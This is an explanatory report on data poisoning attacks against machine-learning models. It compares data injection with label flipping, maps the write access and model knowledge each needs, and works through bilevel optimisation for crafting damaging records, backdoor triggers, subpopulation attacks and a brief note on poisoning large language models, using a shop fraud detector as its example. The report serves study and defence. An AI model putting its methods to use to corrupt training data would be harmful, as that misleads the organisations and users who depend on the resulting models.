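# Poisoning a training set by data injection or by label flipping, and the access each requires

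## What a training record is and two ways to corrupt a set of them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker acts before or between training runs, and the errors appear when the model is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes data poisoning from two related attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises a single input to an already trained model so that its output is wrong. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly.

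An attacker with access only to the data can add their own records to the training set, which is data injection, or change the labels of existing records, which is label flipping. Either way, a model trained on the set learns something false, and researchers often treat the two attacks as one. But they require different write access, since an attacker may be able to add records without being able to change the labels of existing ones.

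### A shop's fraud detector

*Data poisoning in action*, an article from the security company F-Secure on research by its employee Samuel Marchal, illustrates the difference with an online shop. Suppose the shop ships goods before customers pay, and some never do. It wants a model that predicts from the details of a new order whether the customer will pay.

The shop can use its past orders as training records, with one record per order. A record has features, which are whatever the shop knew when the order came in (name, address, items, amount), and a label, which is the answer the model has to learn to predict. The label here is "paid" or "not paid", and the shop treats paid orders as legitimate and unpaid ones as fraudulent. This rule is crude, since an honest customer can forget an invoice, but the shop can apply it automatically to every order it has shipped. Learning from labeled records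 is called supervised learning. The customer fills in most of the features, and the label comes later from the payment system.

Training means choosing the model's parameters. Write xᵢ for the features of order i, yᵢ for its label (1 for "not paid", 0 for "paid") and f(xᵢ) for the probability of non-payment that the model computes. A loss function ℓ measures how far that probability lies from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the sum

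ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

as small as it can. Nothing in the sum tests whether a label is true or whether an order came from a genuine customer, so a false record pulls on the parameters just as a true one does. The whole procedure rests on an assumption that F-Secure spells out, namely that the orders in the training set resemble the orders the model will meet later. Poisoning breaks that assumption on purpose.

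The shop retrains the detector regularly on newer orders because customers and fraudsters change their habits, and each retraining run gives an attacker another chance to insert bad data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same risk in detectors for attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later.

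### Adding a record, editing a label

This example training set has six orders, far too few for a working detector but enough to show both methods. The last three columns give each order's label in the clean set, in the set after one injection, and in the set after one flip.

| Order | Amount | Delivery | Account age | Clean set | After one injection | After one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
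| 1 | €40 | home address | 3 years | paid | paid | paid |
| 2 | €85 | home address | 1 year | paid | paid | paid |
| 3 | €310 | home address | 4 years | paid | paid | paid |
| 4 | €55 | parcel locker | 2 years | paid | paid | paid |
| 5 | €290 | parcel locker | 2 days | not paid | not paid | **paid** |
| 6 | €340 | parcel locker | 1 day | not paid | not paid | not paid |
| 7 | €300 | parcel locker | 1 day | (no such order) | **paid** | (no such order) |

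In the clean set, both large orders from new accounts to a parcel locker went unpaid, so a model could reasonably learn to associate that combination with non-payment. The attacker wants to prevent this. To inject a record, they place order 7 as an ordinary customer and pay for it, which adds a seventh term to the sum of losses and leaves the first six rows unchanged. To flip a label, they get the label of order 5 changed from "not paid" to "paid". The set still has six rows, with the same amounts, addresses and account ages. F-Secure mentions that this can happen at a shop without any break-in, if the customer pays late or persuades customer support to correct the record.

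The general definitions follow the same pattern. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines injection as adding a set Dₚ of m new records to the clean set D, so that the shop unknowingly trains on the union D ∪ Dₚ. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) defines flipping, when there are two possible labels, as selecting some of the existing records and replacing each label yᵢ with 1 − yᵢ. The attacker's budget is the number of records or labels they corrupt, or the share of the set that these make up.

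An injected record also needs a label. It is a mislabelled insertion if the attacker adds it with a wrong label, and a clean-label injection if someone else labels it correctly. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic case of clean-label injection, since anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures or another outside process determines whether it is labelled malicious.

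Order 7 is a clean-label injection. The shop took the label from its own payment records, and the customer did pay, so the record contains no error. It misleads only because the attacker does not intend to pay for the next order like it. F-Secure's own shop example therefore does not quite fit its general definition of poisoning as the insertion of incorrectly labelled data.

An attacker can tamper with a training set in other ways, such as changing the features of training examples while keeping their labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes and puts these in a separate class, input modification. At the shop, this would mean rewriting the amount or address on a stored order, which a customer normally cannot do.

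### Three goals

An attacker's goal is separate from the method used to corrupt the model. Jagielski and colleagues define the possible goals by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs the attacker wants it to keep handling normally.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model less accurate on most inputs. At the shop, the detector would turn away good customers and accept bad ones until the staff stopped relying on it.

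In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors only on inputs they choose, such as the orders they plan to place next month, and wants the model to stay accurate on all others so that nobody investigates. The chosen inputs can be a whole group, such as every order to one district. Jagielski and colleagues call this a subpopulation attack and place it between targeted and availability attacks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they added 126 records and produced a 74% error rate on one such group, while accuracy on the remaining images stayed close to the clean model's.

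A backdoor is a targeted attack activated by a pattern in the input, called the trigger. The attacker plants training records that carry the trigger, and the model learns to give the attacker's preferred answer whenever it is present. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign bore a small yellow sticker. At a shop, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the delivery instructions. The attacker must control inputs both during training and when the model is in use, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs both. This is easier for a shop's customer, because the same order form feeds the training set and, later, the live detector.

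F-Secure calls an availability attack a "denial-of-service attack" and uses "backdoor/Trojan attack" for any attack confined to selected inputs, with or without a trigger. In its main example, an attacker places and pays for a run of orders under one name and address, then orders again with the same details and does not pay. By the definitions above, this is a targeted attack without a trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trigger as a pattern that one can easily apply to any input, whereas this attacker has built up a good history for one customer profile. The distinction is thin here, though, since the attacker also chose the name and address.

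Neither method is tied to a particular goal. For example, Zhao and colleagues list a technique called FLIP, from Jha and colleagues, that creates a backdoor by changing labels alone, without injecting a trigger into the training set.

### Origins

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack, which involved computer worms, to 2006. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked Polygraph, a system that collected suspicious network traffic and derived a worm's signature from the byte strings that the samples shared. Their worm sent a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy contained the same random filler as the copy but lacked the bytes that the exploit needed, so Polygraph tended to group the two and build the signature from the filler. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate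 80% noise, but 50% deliberate noise was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that they assumed an organisation would retrain every week or so. They wrote spam full of ordinary words, and after the filter trained on it, correctly labelled as spam, those words counted against legitimate mail. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless for most people. The number of emails understates how much text the attack added, since 204 of them contained more than six times as many words as the entire original set. Both attacks used injection. Attacks on labels began with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, in which Biggio and colleagues (2011) studied a type of classifier that separates two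 classes by a boundary. They flipped some labels at random and chose others deliberately. According to Goldblum and colleagues, well-chosen flips did damage even when the training method was meant to be robust.

### Two meanings of "label flipping"

Later papers use "label flipping" for two different acts. In the narrow sense, the attacker changes the labels of existing records. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who switch training labels "while leaving the data instances untouched". *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reserves the term for attacks that modify only the labels and credits the idea to Biggio and colleagues. F-Secure likewise describes changing the labels of existing data.

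In the wide sense of label flipping, the attacker adds new records with wrong labels. The clearest example is the "label flipping attack" described by Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker can change the training set only by adding records. Four years later, Gupta and colleagues studied the same family of attacks but used "label flipping" to mean inverting the labels of existing records.

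NIST's taxonomy contains both meanings of label flipping. In the main text, Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversary who generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels and, under targeted poisoning, one who "simply inserts several poisoned samples with the target label". Their glossary defines label flipping more narrowly, as an attack in which the adversary is "restricted to changing the training labels", which excludes inserting samples.

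The ambiguity matters to someone who has to protect a training set, because the two acts need different access, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know how well a learning algorithm copes with wrong labels. To insert a mislabelled record, an attacker needs a channel that accepts new records with labels the attacker chose. Cinà and colleagues mention a real case in which a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. The group did not need to change any picture already in the index.

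To edit a label, the attacker needs access to a record that the system has already stored and that somebody else may have created. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists settings in which people can change labels but not features. For instance, an intruder may have modified the tool that annotators use, or an employee of a data supplier may have access only to the label fields.

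In this report, label flipping means only changing the label of an existing record. A new record with a wrong label is a mislabelled insertion and counts as data injection, even if a paper calls it label flipping. By this definition, the "label flipping" results of Jagielski and colleagues are evidence about what an attacker can do by injection.

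## Who can write records and who can write labels

An attacker can poison a training set only if they can write to it, and most people who can write to one can write only part of it. A shop customer, for example, can add an order but cannot edit another customer's. Access can be divided into six separate permissions: creating a record, choosing its features, choosing its first label, changing the label of one's own record later, changing the label of someone else's record, and deleting a record. A person's "own" record here is one about a case they started, such as an order they placed.

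Injection requires permission to create a record and choose some of its features. Inserting a mislabelled record also requires control over its first label. Label flipping requires permission to change a label. Deleting records is neither injection nor label flipping, but it can do similar harm. If someone removed orders 5 and 6 from the six-order example, the model would have no unpaid orders to learn from, and the staff would have no false record to find.

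| Attacker | Create a record | Choose features | Choose the first label | Change own record's label | Change another's label | Delete a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who controls both order and payment | yes | most | yes, by paying or not | sometimes | no | no |
| Malware author whose file antivirus engines label | yes | yes, if the program still runs | no | no | no | no |
| Annotator who labels a fixed set of items | no | no | yes, for assigned items | has no own records | if the tool allows corrections | no |
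| Twitter user who posts about software flaws | no | some, on existing records | no | has no own records | no | no |
| Insider with full database access | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An annotator who gives a photograph a wrong first label is a borderline case, which this report counts as label flipping. The annotator has not changed a label, because the photograph had none, but the outcome is the same as after a flip. The set contains the same photographs, and one label differs from what an honest annotator would have given.

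Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied the malware author and the Twitter user in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. For the malware author, they rebuilt Drebin, which classifies Android apps as malicious or benign using training labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. They added some of a malicious app's features, such as the permissions it asked for, to benign apps and submitted the results to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 files built from apps that still counted as benign, 10,536 (89%) kept the benign label. So an attacker who cannot write labels may still be able to predict which label a file will get.

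The researchers left another 7,785 files out of that percentage. Drebin's data set listed the original apps as benign, but VirusTotal now labeled them malicious, probably because antivirus products had begun to detect them, so labels can change even without an attacker.

The Twitter user attacks a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. Each record is a vulnerability from a public database, so nobody can create one by tweeting. But some features are counts of tweets and of the words in them, and anyone with a few accounts can raise those counts. This is input modification, since it neither adds records nor changes labels.

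### What NIST's terms cover

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that someone attacking a predictive model may have, two of which concern the training set. "Training data control" means that the attacker can insert or modify training records. "Label limit" is actually a restriction, in which the attacker does not control the labels of the records they poison. Clean-label attacks assume this restriction.

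These terms separate the malware author, who has training data control under a label limit, from the customer, the annotator and the insider, who have training data control and no label limit. They don't distinguish those three from one another, although the customer can affect only their own orders, the annotator only labels, and the insider everything. NIST's glossary entry for *training data control* is broader still, since it covers any attacker who "controls some or all of the training data".

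An attacker's access also depends on whose records they can write and how long the labels can still change. Suppose the shop takes a snapshot on the first of every month, copying all records and labels for one training run. It treats a label as final 90 days after the order, a cut-off known as label maturity. If a customer orders on 10 March and has not paid by 1 April, the April snapshot labels the order "not paid". If they pay on 20 April, the May snapshot labels it "paid". The customer cannot change the label by paying after 8 June, but an insider can change it for as long as the shop keeps the record.

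If the shop left orders out of its snapshots until their labels were final, the same late payment would not flip a label. The order would enter the training set once, as "paid", and would be an ordinary clean-label injection. Whether the customer has flipped a label or injected a record can therefore depend on when the shop adds orders to its snapshots.

Other descriptions of attackers divide the permissions differently. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can manipulate only labels, only features, or both. This division is closer to the one in the table, but the paper assumes throughout that the attacker adds records to the set, so it does not cover an annotator who can only relabel existing items.

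Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, come closer to the question of who is writing. Their method for assessing risk has the owner of a system fill in a questionnaire about one particular attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The ability to alter or inject training records is one item, and access to labels is another. The owner scores each item from 0 to 1, and the feasibility of an attack a starts from the product of the scores of the items it needs:

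F(a) = score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₖ

Multiplying the scores makes sense because an attack fails if any necessary permission is missing. If the malware author scores 0 for label access, every attack that needs control of labels gets a feasibility of 0, however easily the author can add files. But a customer's score of 0.3 for label access could mean either that they can change all of their own labels or that they can change a few of everybody's.

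### Ordinary use and stored labels

According to F-Secure, an attacker only has to use the shop's site to inject data, because the site generates both the record and its label. Flipping labels, it says, requires changing ones the shop has already stored, which most attackers can't do directly.

At the shop, this is true of other people's orders. Any customer can add an order of their own, but marking a stranger's unpaid order as paid requires an insider's access, a break-in or a mistake by the staff. It is less true of the attacker's own orders, because paying an invoice late is also ordinary use of a shop, and F-Secure itself gives late payment as a way to flip a label. For the customer, then, the important distinction is between their own records and everyone else's.

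The claim about injection also depends on how the system produces labels. A customer controls both the order and its label, but the malware author controls only the file. Ordinary use therefore lets the malware author make a clean-label injection but not a mislabelled insertion, and F-Secure's phrase about generating data points "and corresponding labels" does not apply to them.

The claim reverses for annotators, who can flip labels through ordinary use of their tool but need extra access to inject records. Suppose a company collects 50,000 product photographs and sends them to annotators through a labelling tool. Each annotator can deliberately mislabel any photograph on their list, but the tool doesn't let them add one. To do that, they would need access to the collection process. Chatbot users who rate a model's answers are in a similar position.

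The exploit predictor fits neither pattern, because the public can write features but cannot add vulnerabilities or edit labels directly. F-Secure's rule therefore describes systems in which outsiders supply the records and the organisation controls the labels. Many fraud and spam detectors work that way, but the rule does not follow from the definitions of data injection and label flipping.

### Knowledge of the model

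Write access determines which changes an attacker can make. Knowledge of the model, its training data and its features helps them choose changes that will work. An insider usually has both, so the two are easy to confuse. A customer can add a record by placing an order without knowing anything about the detector, and a former employee may know exactly how the detector works but be unable to change any records.

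Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge into three groups. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and for these the NIST taxonomy refers to the FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues, which describes an attacker along four dimensions:

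- **Features:** which features the attacker knows about and can read.
- **Algorithm:** what they know about the learning algorithm, and hence which algorithm they use for their own experiments.
- **Instances:** which labelled training records they have.
- **Leverage:** which features they can write.

In FAIL, the features, algorithm and instances dimensions describe what an attacker knows, and leverage describes write access. An attacker may be able to change a feature without being able to read it. If a shop computes a risk score from the delivery address, for example, a customer changes that score by choosing a different address, but they never see it and may not know it exists. FAIL has no dimension for labels because Suciu and colleagues assume that somebody other than the attacker assigns them. It therefore describes the "choose features" column in the table in more detail but doesn't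 cover the label columns.

An attacker who lacks knowledge of the victim's system can partly make up for it with a surrogate model. They collect data that resembles the victim's training set, train their own model on it, and test whether the planned poisoned records have the desired effect on that model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) classes these attacks separately from those that require perfect knowledge of the system. They depend on transferability, meaning that records that mislead the surrogate also mislead the real model.

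F-Secure says that the attacker's knowledge need not be exact and that surrogate data from the same distribution can substitute for the training set. Suciu and colleagues measured how far this holds for the Drebin malware detector by simulating 1,717 attacks, each meant to get one particular malicious app past the detector, and removing one of the attacker's advantages at a time.

| What the attacker lacked | Worked on the attacker's own model | Also worked on the real detector |
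|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| the exact training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training records | 69% | 27% |
| all the training records, but had 8,514 similar ones | 53% | 21% |
| knowledge of 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| knowledge of 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| write access to about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Similar data was a fair substitute for real training records. An attacker with 8,514 apps of their own succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 27% for one with 8,514 apps from the actual training set. Unknown features were a much bigger obstacle. Only 12% of those attacks worked, when the attacker would have expected 77% to. An attacker would face this obstacle at a business that computes features its customers never see.

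Hiding features from an attacker does not protect every system, however. In the researchers' tests on an image classifier, an attacker who could not see 39% of each picture still succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 70% for one who knew everything. Neighbouring parts of a photograph carry much of the same information, which may explain why hiding some of them matters less.

A surrogate does not let an attacker change features they have no permission to change. Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge when they tested attacks on the exploit predictor, but only 6% of the attacks succeeded, because most of the useful features came from sources that tweets could not change. They found a similar effect in a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, where attacks succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the features that change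 over time, and 5% when the attacker could influence few. For the defender, this suggests drawing features from several unrelated sources, so that no single outsider can write most of a record.

### How often outsiders have access

The most direct figures come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues' *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, both of which a backdoor attack requires.

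These figures probably understate how many outsiders can write a record. Grosse and colleagues asked whether training data was "accessible" to third parties, which does not separate reading the data from adding to it. They also group a company's clients with its employees as insiders. The owner of our shop could truthfully answer that no third party has access to the training data, even though every customer adds a record with each order. The researchers note that they learned only about channels the respondents knew of, and that the real exposure may be higher.

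Among survey respondents who said that their training data was inaccessible, about 42% took at least 1% of it from public sources such as the internet, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. An outsider might be able to alter this public data before the company collects it. The survey did not establish what checks the companies ran on public data, so it is unclear how often that would work.

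Grosse and colleagues also compared the survey answers with what attack researchers assume. Of 16 poisoning papers that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the others altered more. In the survey, the public share of the data was usually either zero or large, and rarely between 10% and 30%. To contribute even 10% of the training set of a shop with 100,000 genuine orders, an attacker would have to place more than 11,000 of their own. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend large shares for networks of industrial sensors. Many of these devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same security holes, so compromising a thousand may take little more effort than compromising one.

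Label flipping has no comparable figure. Grosse and colleagues distinguish changes to records from changes to labels when they describe the attacks, but none of their 43 questions is about who can change a label.

Access is also disputed for large language models. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that poisoning papers rarely justify the assumption that an attacker can reach the data. Developers filter the text they collect from the web, and they supervise the people who write and rate examples for later training. However, the paper's overview of the literature uses "partial access" both for attackers who inject examples and for those who modify existing ones, so it does not show which kind of access is less realistic to assume.

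Other surveys measure incidents or worries. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning. That is hard to reconcile with *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners which concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. Attacks may have increased in between, but the newer figure comes from a poll for ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. It is also unclear how the managers could tell poisoning from error, since a false label looks the same whether somebody planted it or made a mistake. The accountancy firm PwC asked about worries between May and July 2026. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders'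 AI threat list* (2026) reports that data poisoning was one of three AI-enabled attacks that more than half of the leaders surveyed put in their top five. Only about half of companies in the PwC survey had classified their data by sensitivity, a more basic task than working out who can write to it.

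## How data injection works

An injected record has no effect until the organisation trains a model on it, and before then the attacker can lose the record or most of its influence. The table follows order 7 from the six-order example, which the attacker paid for and placed from a day-old account.

| Step | What happens to order 7 | How the attacker can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The attacker submits the order form | The current detector rejects the order, so the shop never ships it and never labels it |
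| Features | The shop stores the address and amount and computes other features, such as the number of recent orders to the same locker | The computed features differ from what the attacker planned |
| Labelling | The payment system marks the order "paid" | The payment arrives after the snapshot, and the order enters as "not paid" |
| Snapshot | The shop copies the order into the next training set | The shop trains on a sample of orders, merges duplicates or filters out unusual ones |
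| Training | The order adds one term to the sum of losses | Similar genuine orders outweigh it, or the model already predicts its label |
| Use | The attacker places the order they don't intend to pay for | The shop has since retrained without the old order, or with many newer ones |

A late payment can even work against the attacker, because the detector learns that such orders go unpaid until a later snapshot corrects the label. Some organisations also retrain only on cases that the current model got wrong. Nelson and colleagues point out that someone attacking a spam filter retrained this way must write emails that the filter currently misjudges, because other emails never reach the training set.

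In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack on a bank in which some of the injected records never reach the training set. They added artificial frauds to real transfers from an Italian bank and retrained six kinds of detector every one or two weeks over a two-month attack. Their attacker has taken over customers' accounts and sends money out of them. If the detector misses a transfer, the bank stores it as legitimate and uses it in the next retraining, so the attacker can try a larger sum. If the detector catches a transfer, the bank discards the record and freezes the account, so the attacker can no longer use that account.

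Attackers with partial or no knowledge of the detector were caught between 55% and 91% of the time. By then they had still stolen an average of between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the setting. These sums don't measure the effect of poisoning alone, because every missed transfer stole money whether or not it later changed the model. The study shows that an attacker can insert mislabelled data without controlling the labels, because the bank itself marked the fraudulent transfers as legitimate when its detector missed them.

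Paladini and colleagues also gave older transfers less weight in training. A transfer t hours old counted e^(−t/4380) times as much as a new one, or about 37% as much after half a year. Under such a scheme, an attacker who stops injecting records gradually loses influence.

### Computing the most damaging record

An attacker can choose records by guesswork, for example by paying for orders that resemble the ones they plan not to pay for. F-Secure notes that the attacker cannot then predict how much each order will change the detector. An attacker who knows or can approximate both the training set and the learning algorithm can calculate which record would do the most damage.

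Write D for the clean training set, w for the model's parameters, and (x′, y′) for the attacker's record, with features x′ and label y′. T is the training loss, which is the sum of losses that the shop minimises, usually with a penalty on large parameters. The attacker also needs a set V of test inputs and their correct labels, and L is the model's total loss on V. The attacker's problem is then:

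maximise L(V, w*) by choosing x′,

where w* is the w that minimises T(D ∪ {(x′, y′)}, w).

The first line, the outer problem, is the attacker's search for the record that gives the trained model the largest error on V. The second line, the inner problem, is the shop's ordinary training. Researchers call the combination a bilevel optimisation problem.

The choice of V determines the attack's goal. For an availability attack, V has to be a large sample that represents the inputs the model will receive. For a targeted attack, V contains only the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

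x′ affects L only through training, so trying every possible record would mean retraining the model for each one. An attacker can instead calculate how L would respond to a small change in x′ and move x′ in the direction that raises L fastest, a method called gradient ascent. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) sets out the calculation, which goes as follows for a model with one parameter.

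Training stops where a small change in w no longer lowers the training loss, so ∂T/∂w = 0. If the attacker shifts x′ slightly, w* has to shift too, or that equation would no longer hold. Differentiating it gives

∂²T/∂x′∂w + (∂²T/∂w²) · dw*/dx′ = 0,

and therefore

dw*/dx′ = −(∂²T/∂x′∂w) / (∂²T/∂w²).

Multiplying this by ∂L/∂w gives the effect of x′ on the attacker's objective. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the reasoning is the same.

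A simple model makes the formula easy to check. Suppose w is an estimate of the average order amount, and training minimises T = ½ Σ(w − xᵢ)² over 100 orders, one of them the attacker's. Then ∂²T/∂w² is 100 and ∂²T/∂x′∂w is −1, so dw*/dx′ is 1/100. The attacker raises the average by €1 for every €100 they add to their own order, as expected for an average of 100 orders.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied the method to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. Their procedure has six steps:

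1. Train the SVM on the clean set.
2. Copy a record from one class and give the copy the other class's label.
3. Retrain with the copy included.
4. Calculate how the loss on V would change with each of the copy's features.
5. Move the features a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss on V almost stops growing.

The attacker copies a record, changes only the copy's features and not its label, and adds it to the training set as a new record. Since the original is left alone, the result is a mislabelled insertion.

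The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with SVMs that told two digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). Each SVM trained on only 100 images, so one added image made up about 1% of the set. In the runs they show, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though results varied a lot between runs because the training sets were so small. The mislabelled copy did more harm after optimisation, so the harm came from its features as well as its wrong label. Optimisation also made the images look more like the digit on their label. For instance, it straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1.

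The procedure has limits even for an attacker who knows everything. It finds a record that does more damage than slight variations of it would, but perhaps not the most damaging one possible. With a straight boundary, the loss keeps growing as the record moves further away, so the researchers had to confine the record to a plausible range. An SVM's boundary also depends only on records that lie on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. If the moving record ends up beyond the margin on the correct side for its label, it has no influence on the boundary and the search stops.

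The attacker must also turn the answer into a real record. Any grid of pixel values is an image, but few combinations of numbers correspond to an order that someone could place. Biggio and colleagues left this problem open. In the bank study, the detectors started from 174 features, many of them totals and averages over a customer's past transfers. The attacker directly controlled only the number, amounts and timing of their own transfers, so they had to search for sequences of transfers that would produce suitable totals.

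Attackers may not need the full bilevel calculation. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers with straight boundaries by placing each mislabelled record where records of the opposite class are most common. This shortcut requires no retraining, and the attacker needs only similar data of their own. The positions were far from those the bilevel calculation produces, but the damage was comparable, and sometimes greater when the model had only a weak penalty on large parameters.

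### F-Secure's experiment

F-Secure used the bilevel method to compare an availability attack with a targeted one. Marchal generated 200 training records in two classes, red and blue, which stand in for the shop's legitimate and fraudulent orders. He gave each record only two features so that he could plot them, then trained two models on the data. Logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, classified 91.5% of test records correctly. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can separate them with a curved boundary, classified 95% correctly.

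One optimised record bent the SVM's boundary nearby but barely changed the model's accuracy, so Marchal added more. In the availability attack, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53%, little better than guessing, and the SVM's fell from 95% to 81.5%. In the targeted attack, he made the model classify a chosen blue record as red, which took 21 added records for logistic regression and 12 for the SVM.

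Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes the same experiment with slightly different figures. It gives 56% instead of 53% for logistic regression, which it calls "linear regression", and adds that the availability attack used 100 records against each model. With 200 genuine records, those made up a third of the final set. The targeted attacks needed much less, about 9.5% of the final set for logistic regression and 5.7% for the SVM. At a shop with 100,000 genuine orders, an attacker would have to place 50,000 orders to make up a third of the final set. The experiment therefore shows how heavy poisoning affects two models, but it gives little indication of what a customer could do to a working shop.

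| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after availability attack | Records needed to change one chosen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.5% | 53% (56% in the second account) | 21 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 95% | 81.5% | 12 |

The difference between the models comes from how far one record's influence reaches. With two features, logistic regression has three parameters, which set the position and slope of its line, and every record affects all three. When the attacker puts mislabelled records far out on the wrong side, the whole line tilts, and the model misclassifies genuine records far from the false ones.

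The RBF SVM scores a new input x by comparing it with the training records:

score(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, αᵢ is the weight given to record i in training, and γ and b are constants. The exponential shrinks quickly with distance, so a false record mainly affects inputs close to it. The SVM can misclassify a small region around the false records and still classify the rest correctly. To lower its accuracy across the whole input space, the attacker has to spread false records throughout that space.

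In a targeted attack, that same flexibility helps the attacker, who wants one wrong answer and no other changes. An island provides this. Consistent with this, Marchal's false records formed a tighter group than in the availability attack. Logistic regression can't make a local exception. To change its answer for one blue record, the attacker must push the line past that record, but the genuine blue records that would end up on the wrong side pull the line back.

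F-Secure concludes that complex models generally resist availability attacks better than simple ones. It bases this on only two models and one artificial data set, which is weak evidence, and other work suggests the opposite. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* argues that complexity can only be compared between models that use the same learning algorithm, and that the more complex of these tends to be more vulnerable. Cinà and colleagues found this for both SVMs and logistic regression, where weakening the penalty on large parameters made availability attacks more effective.

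These findings are compatible if "complex" refers to two different properties. A weak penalty lets each record change the parameters more, which helps an attacker whatever their goal. A curved boundary limits each record's effect to a smaller area, which hinders an availability attack but helps a targeted one. F-Secure's comparison is mostly about the shape of the boundary, so a shop could not assume that a more complex detector would always be safer.

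### Outnumbering a subgroup

The subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues targets a whole group of inputs and does not require the attacker to know the victim's training set. The attacker collects similar data, picks a group, and adds records that resemble its members but all have the same wrong label. The researchers tried adding half as many poisoned records as the group had genuine training records, an equal number, and twice as many.

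The budget therefore depends on the size of the group and hardly at all on the size of the training set. Suppose 150 of a shop's 100,000 orders went to one district, and most of them were never paid for. At α = 1, the attacker places and pays for 150 orders to that district, about 0.15% of the set. The training set then contains at least as many paid orders as unpaid ones for the district, so the detector should be unlikely to flag the next one. As a customer, this attacker can inject correctly labeled orders, whereas the attacker in the experiments chose wrong labels.

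The researchers selected some groups by known characteristics, such as age, race and gender. They found others by running the data through a neural network and clustering records with similar representations, normally into 100 groups. Clustering usually gave the attacker better targets, probably because the model could treat a clustered group separately from the rest of the data.

The next table shows the increase in error rate, in percentage points, on new members of the attacked group, averaged over the five groups with the largest increases. The groups come from clustering. "Small" and "large" refer to the networks. For faces and reviews, the small version is an existing network with only its last part retrained.

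| Data | Model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | small | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | large | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Faces, classified by gender | small | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Faces, classified by gender | large | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | small | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | large | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
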